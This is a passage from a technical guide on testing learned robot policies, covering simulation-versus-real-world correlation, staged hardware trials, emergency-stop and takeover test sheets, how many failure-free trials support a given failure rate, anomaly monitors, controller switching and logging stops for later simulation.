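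The team then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of noise in the robot's movements. Without sliding or noise, the correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the path score. One policy that used a colour camera had a path score of 0.80 in the original simulator, 0.64 without sliding and 0.61 on the robot. The team used the same nine policies and the same room to choose the settings and to measure the improvement, so the correlation might be lower for new policies.

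A single setting turns sliding off, but people have to know about it. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) found that Habitat still allowed sliding by default. Most of the published code it checked turned sliding off, but the code for one method, FGPrompt, left it on for both training and testing.

### Finding objects in real homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, sent a wheeled robot to find objects such as a couch or a toilet in six homes that it had never visited. They compared three methods, with 60 real attempts each:

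| Method | How it works | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Builds a map and explores the nearest unknown area | 78% | 80% |
| Modular learning | Builds the same map, and a learned policy chooses where to explore | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end learning | One network turns camera images into movements | 77% | 23% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.79, and the simulator ranks the methods correctly. But it scores them within 4 points of each other, even though one of them fails in three out of four real attempts.

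The end-to-end network depended on simulated images, which look different from real ones. The learned part of the modular method receives only a map of obstacles and objects, which looks much the same in simulation and reality. Gervet and colleagues also tried four versions of the end-to-end policy in one home. The versions that did better in simulation did worse in reality. Their success rates were 77%, 71%, 61% and 48% on the simulated benchmark and 0%, 0%, 10% and 30% in the home, where each version had only ten attempts.

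Even the modular method failed for different reasons in simulation and in the real world. Five of its six real failures came from depth-sensor errors, such as those caused by reflections in mirrors, whereas the simulator provided perfect depth readings. More than half of its simulated failures came from misidentified objects, which caused none of the real failures. An engineer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have started with object recognition instead of depth sensing.

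### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

Many recent policies for robot arms can attempt a wide range of tasks from written instructions, so testing them on hardware is slow. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a short video of a real scene into a simulated copy, and *DREAM* (2026) also reconstructs the real scene. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) uses a large library of simulated scenes, and *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) extends it to cluttered ones. *RoboWorld* replaces the physics engine with a learned video model.

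| Simulated test | What it compared | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Six reconstructed scenes | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| *DREAM* | Three policies on two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects | 0.96 |
| *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* | Five policies picking objects from clutter | 0.79 |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies on a shared set of real tests | 0.989 |

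These are much better than Habitat's original 0.18, but not every simulator does as well. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators with 1,115 real trials of five policies and reported average correlations of 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. In the best simulator, as in reality, unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble and changed layouts came next. In another, changed layouts were by far the hardest condition. Training the policies a little further on simulated data raised the best simulator's correlation to 0.88, probably because the policies got used to its images. Jain and colleagues found the same benefit, but also that too much of this training made the correlation worse.

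A test that is too easy also predicts real-world performance poorly. Jain and colleagues trained their policies for LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, and then tested them on it. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good.

The size and direction of the error differ between simulators. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. Among paired attempts with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot. One reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm pushed it out of place. *DREAM*, by contrast, usually underestimated real success, by 7 to 14 points. Engineers therefore have to measure the error for their own simulator and task, rather than apply a standard discount to simulated scores.

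Safety is harder to predict from simulation than success. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each task a rule that the robot could break while still completing the task, for example by knocking something over. They compared three policies in simulation and on a real Franka arm under 12 matched combinations of policy, task and condition, with 30 attempts each. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for rule violations, even though the same accidents happened in both settings.

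Some of that disagreement may be noise. With 30 attempts, a true violation rate of 20% can easily show up as anywhere from 6% to 34%. The real scenes were also approximate copies, and people judged the real violations while software judged the simulated ones. Still, the result matters to engineers who plan to test stops and takeovers in simulation, because a simulator that accurately predicts how often an arm picks up a cup may not predict how often the arm drops it after a restart.

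### The order of trials

Each stage of testing removes some of the simulator's assumptions, but the early stages also add protections that the robot won't have in service.

| Stage | What it can reveal | How it differs from normal service |
|---|---|---|
| A second simulator | Reliance on the quirks of one physics engine | Both simulators may omit the same events |
| The real control software with simulated physics | Wrong joint order, units or settings, and faulty switching between controllers | Motors and sensors still behave as modelled |
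| The robot on a support | Real delays, heat, vibration and wrong motor settings | A rope pulls on the robot and prevents falls |
| A fenced area | Falls, restarts, floor problems and weak batteries | Only trained staff are present, and there may be mats |
| Limited service | Visitors, cleaning, radio interference and long shifts | Working hours are short and an operator stays nearby |

Some teams combine the first two stages. *Learning Expressive Humanoid Locomotion from Monocular Runway Videos for Robot Fashion Shows* (2026) tested a catwalk policy in the MuJoCo simulator with the real robot's controller. The humanoid then walked a 5-metre line in safety belts that stayed loose unless it fell. *Booster Lab* (2026) ran its policies in two more simulators after training and used the failures to adjust the randomisation before training again.

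If possible, engineers should also connect the robot's own computer to the simulated physics, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) recommends it for measuring delays and testing how the system handles hardware faults. For example, an engineer can unplug a sensor at this stage without risking a crash.

Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, describes the whole testing sequence for a Unitree G1 robot that performs a Japanese festival dance. He trained 11 versions of the policy, changing one thing each time, and tested all of them on the robot. A crane protected the robot during the first run, and it danced without the crane only after a clean run with it.

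The hardware trials exposed a fault that had not appeared in simulation. Besides the neural network, the exported policy file contained settings that the robot applies to its motors, such as joint stiffness. The training software sometimes wrote wrong values for these settings without an error message. The network was correct and worked well in simulation, but the real robot trembled, veered and fell. Shehata then wrote an automatic check that detects a corrupted file before anyone loads it onto the robot. Other teams can compare the exported settings with the intended ones before every hardware test.

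Simulated reward was also a poor predictor of which version would dance best on the robot. The second version earned 40.3 in simulation but finished the dance only on a foam mat, with someone steadying it. The third trained with drifting errors in its estimate of its own position, which lowered its simulated reward to 35.4, but on the robot it danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a rope.

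Safety equipment can cause failures as well as hide them. Later versions of one policy performed well on a hard floor but fell on foam, because the simulated floor had always been rigid. A team that tested only on foam safety mats might have rejected a good policy. A safety rope can also disturb the robot, as it did with Dong and colleagues' humanoid. Engineers should record the tension in the rope and discard any trial in which the rope carried more than a small part of the robot's weight.

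Short trials miss problems that build up slowly. Shehata's simulated episodes lasted 10 seconds, and 99.7% ended without a failure. If each 10-second stretch of the 9.7-minute dance carried an independent 0.3% risk of failure, the robot would complete only about 84% of performances. The real robot did complete the dance, but it finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point, which could matter on a small stage.

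### A test sheet for omitted events

Once the robot can do its ordinary task, engineers test it on the events from their list. The example sheet below is for a humanoid that carries boxes. Its numbers are invented, and each team should set its own according to the harm a failure could cause.

| Event | Moment of onset | Trials on the robot | Pass criterion | Matched run without the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
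| Emergency stop | Random points in the stride, with and without a box | 60, on a slack rope | Stands still within 3 seconds, without falling or dropping the box | Same route and load, no button press |
| Takeover for 2 seconds | While walking, turning and reaching | 60 | Delivers the box after handback, with no sudden joint movement | Same delivery, no takeover |
| Takeover for 1 minute | While carrying a box | 60 | Same, from wherever the operator leaves the robot | Same delivery, no takeover |
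| Radio link lost for 5 seconds | While walking towards a person-sized dummy | 60 | Stops at least 1 metre away, then resumes only on command | Same approach with a working link |
| Lift by a hoist | While standing and in mid-stride | 60 | Relaxes its legs within half a second and stands when lowered | Same hoist attached but slack |
| Weak battery | From the start of the run | 60 | No falls, and no more than 10% slower | Same route with a full battery |

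Engineers should run each row in simulation first, many more times and with wider variation in timing than on the real robot. *AGILE* (2026) runs random tests alongside scripted ones, which give every simulated robot the same sequence of commands. A script can trigger the stop at the same point in the stride for each new version of the policy, so a change in the result is more likely to come from the policy.

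The pass criterion has to include task success, because a robot that does nothing breaks few safety rules. Peng and colleagues found that policies not trained for their tasks looked safe in 78% to 83% of simulated attempts, although they almost never succeeded. In half to four-fifths of those safe attempts, the robot never touched any object relevant to the task.

Comparing matched runs with and without an event shows whether the event caused the failure. Real runs never match exactly, but engineers can bring them closer by marking the starting position with tape, keeping the battery within a narrow range and alternating runs with and without the event. Suppose that in 60 pairs of runs, the robot fails only with the event in 9 pairs and only without it in 2. The event then adds about 7 failures per 60 runs, or 12 percentage points to the failure rate. If the event had no effect, a split at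 least as uneven as 9 to 2 would still occur about 7% of the time, so the team needs more pairs to be confident that the event matters.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

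$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A robot that passes all 60 trials on the test sheet could still have a failure rate as high as 4.9%, or about one in every 20 events, at 95% confidence. To show a failure rate below 1% at the same confidence, the robot needs 299 trials without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

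| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One version of Shehata's dancing robot completed three full routines in a row. That is strong evidence that the robot can perform the dance, but it is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

A single failure considerably raises the number of trials needed. Under the Clopper–Pearson method, a team with one failure needs 93 trials to show a failure rate below 5%, and 473 to show one below 1%. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses this method for the error bars on its simulated and real scores. If engineers change the policy to fix the cause of the failure, the count starts again at zero, because the earlier successes came from a different policy.

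The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real service. A set of 299 emergency stops by one robot on one floor in one afternoon provides little information about how a worn robot would stop on wet tiles. Sixty trials split evenly over six kinds of event support a 5% limit on the failure rate for that mixture, but only a 26% limit for each kind of event on its own.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the event happens. If someone presses the emergency stop once every eight hours of operation and 1% of stops end in a fall, a robot falls once every 800 hours on average. A fleet of 100 robots working eight hours a day would average one fall a day.

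Simulation can reduce the number of real trials if the two agree case by case. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few paired real ones. A simple version of the idea corrects the simulated average by the average difference between the n pairs:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{s}_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - s_i)$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired runs, the simulated robot succeeds 45 times and the real one 40 times, a gap of 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 92 − 10 = 82%. If the real robot also fails in all five pairs where the simulated one fails, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, compared with nearly 6 for the real trials alone. If the two never fail in the same pair, the standard error is almost 8 points, so adding the simulated runs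 makes the estimate less precise. The extra simulated runs also brought no benefit in SureSim's low-correlation test.

For an emergency stop, then, engineers need paired stops before they can count simulated ones as evidence. Agreement on ordinary walking isn't enough.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

No set of tests covers everything, so a deployed robot needs to detect when something is wrong. Its software can start with simple checks that compare foot load, time since the last radio packet, motor temperatures and battery voltage with fixed limits.

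For conditions that nobody listed, engineers can train a model to predict the next sensor readings during normal operation and measure how wrong it is:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{o_{t,j}-\hat{o}_{t,j}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

Here o is one of m readings, ô is its prediction and σ is the usual size of the error for that reading. A sudden rise in the error suggests that the robot is in a situation its training did not cover. If engineers set the alarm at a level that only one normal reading in a thousand exceeds, a robot that takes 50 readings a second would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. Requiring five high errors in a row makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection by only a tenth of a second.

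This kind of alarm doesn't identify the cause, and it can miss slow changes such as wear. It also can't determine whether the robot is still able to stop safely. Sun and colleagues' stoppability monitor estimates this, but its threshold is hard to set. In simulation, the most cautious setting identified 99.4% of the states from which a stop would fail, but only 62.1% of the safe ones. The least cautious setting identified 98.9% of the safe states but missed nearly a fifth of the unsafe ones.

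On five new runs of a real G1, the monitor detected 94.1% of unsafe states but also flagged 30.0% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues consider this caution desirable, since a false alarm does less harm than a broken robot. But unsafe states are rare in normal work. If 2% of states were unsafe, about 94% of the alarms would be false. Staff who see that many needless stops may switch the monitor off.

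The team also argues that detecting more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a level on an industrial scale for the reliability of safety functions. The monitor reached that rate in simulation but not on the real robot. The monitor also has a reality gap. When the simulated floor had more friction than in training, detection of unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot's feet gripped the floor and it tipped over them as it stopped.

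### When to switch to a simpler controller

The robot should switch to the simpler controller when that controller is more likely than the policy to bring it to a safe state. Waiting for certainty can leave too little time to reach one. Switching too early can cause a fall if the robot has one foot in the air and the simpler controller is designed to start with both feet on the ground.

The switch between controllers also needs testing. Shehata measured a switch from the G1's factory walking controller to a learned balance policy. The factory software relaxes the motors before it releases control, so the robot had no torque for 45 to 140 milliseconds and its knees sagged by 3 to 5 degrees. The new controller was already running and copying the robot's current joint angles, so its first commands didn't jerk the joints.

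Two earlier designs failed. One used the ankle stiffness normal for walking, and the robot slowly collapsed. The other moved the joints towards the policy's default pose, and the body tipped forward by 20 degrees within two seconds. The working version holds the robot's current pose with stiff ankles and blends in the balance policy over three seconds. The robot has to be standing still before the switch, so these results don't show that it would work in mid-stride.

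The conditions for switching back to the policy should be stricter than the conditions for switching away from it. If the robot switches back as soon as the alarm clears, it may alternate between two controllers several times a second. Before allowing the switch back, engineers can require a stable pose and several seconds of normal readings, as well as a person's approval after any contact or fall.

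### From a logged stop back to the simulator

Every stop in service is a free test, provided that the robot records enough to reproduce it. Shehata recorded joint positions, speeds, estimated torques and body motion 100 times a second in every trial. For a stop, the log should also contain:

- who or what triggered it, the fault code and the stop category
- the sensor readings, the actions that the policy proposed and the actions that the robot carried out, from at least ten seconds before the stop to ten seconds after handback
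- the policy's memory at the stop and at handback, if it has one
- the version of the policy, its motor settings and the software on the robot
- battery voltage, motor temperatures, load and the age of each radio packet
- video, where privacy rules allow it, and the operator's reason in a sentence

The operator's sentence is easy to leave out and hard to replace, because joint angles don't show why someone pressed the button.

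Suppose a robot falls after a visitor takes a box out of its hands. The event can return to the simulator as follows:

1. An engineer replays the last few seconds before the fall in simulation. The simulated robot stays up, because the simulator lacks the visitor's pull and the sudden loss of weight.
2. The engineer adds the pull and removes the box at the recorded moment, then adjusts the force until the simulated motion matches the log.
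3. The engineer turns this single case into an event with a range of forces, directions, box weights and moments in the stride.
4. The team retrains the policy with some of these variations and keeps others for testing. If the logs contain several similar falls, at least one of the real ones should stay out of training too.
5. The new policy goes through the whole test sheet again, including the rows that the old one passed, because training on one event can make the response to another worse.
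6. The event gets its own row on the sheet, and the policy repeats the hardware stages before it returns to service.

### Fine-tuning on the robot

If the simulator can't reproduce an event, or the last few failures depend on details of contact, the policy can keep learning on the robot. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu, Jeffrey Wu and Sergey Levine, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a well-known method for robot arms. An operator first demonstrates the task a few dozen times, and the team trains a network to recognise success from camera images. The arm then practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the arm gets stuck. The learning algorithm reuses old experience, including the demonstrations and corrections, so it needs far less practice than PPO.

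With HIL-SERL, robot arms learned to do tasks such as inserting computer memory and assembling furniture with near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on real robots. On average, the trained policies succeeded about twice as often as policies trained to imitate people, and worked 1.8 times as fast. HIL-SERL starts from demonstrations, but engineers can use the same training loop to improve a policy already trained in simulation.

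Somebody has to supervise throughout training to correct the arm, reset objects and press the emergency stop if necessary. This is practical for two hours with an arm behind a fence, but much harder with a humanoid, which can break itself in one fall. An event that happens once every eight hours would probably not occur in a two-hour session, so the operator has to stage it.

Because the policy now learns from real stops, engineers should repeat the test with and without an operator after each session. They should also freeze the policy before returning it to service, since further learning would change the policy that passed the 299 trials.
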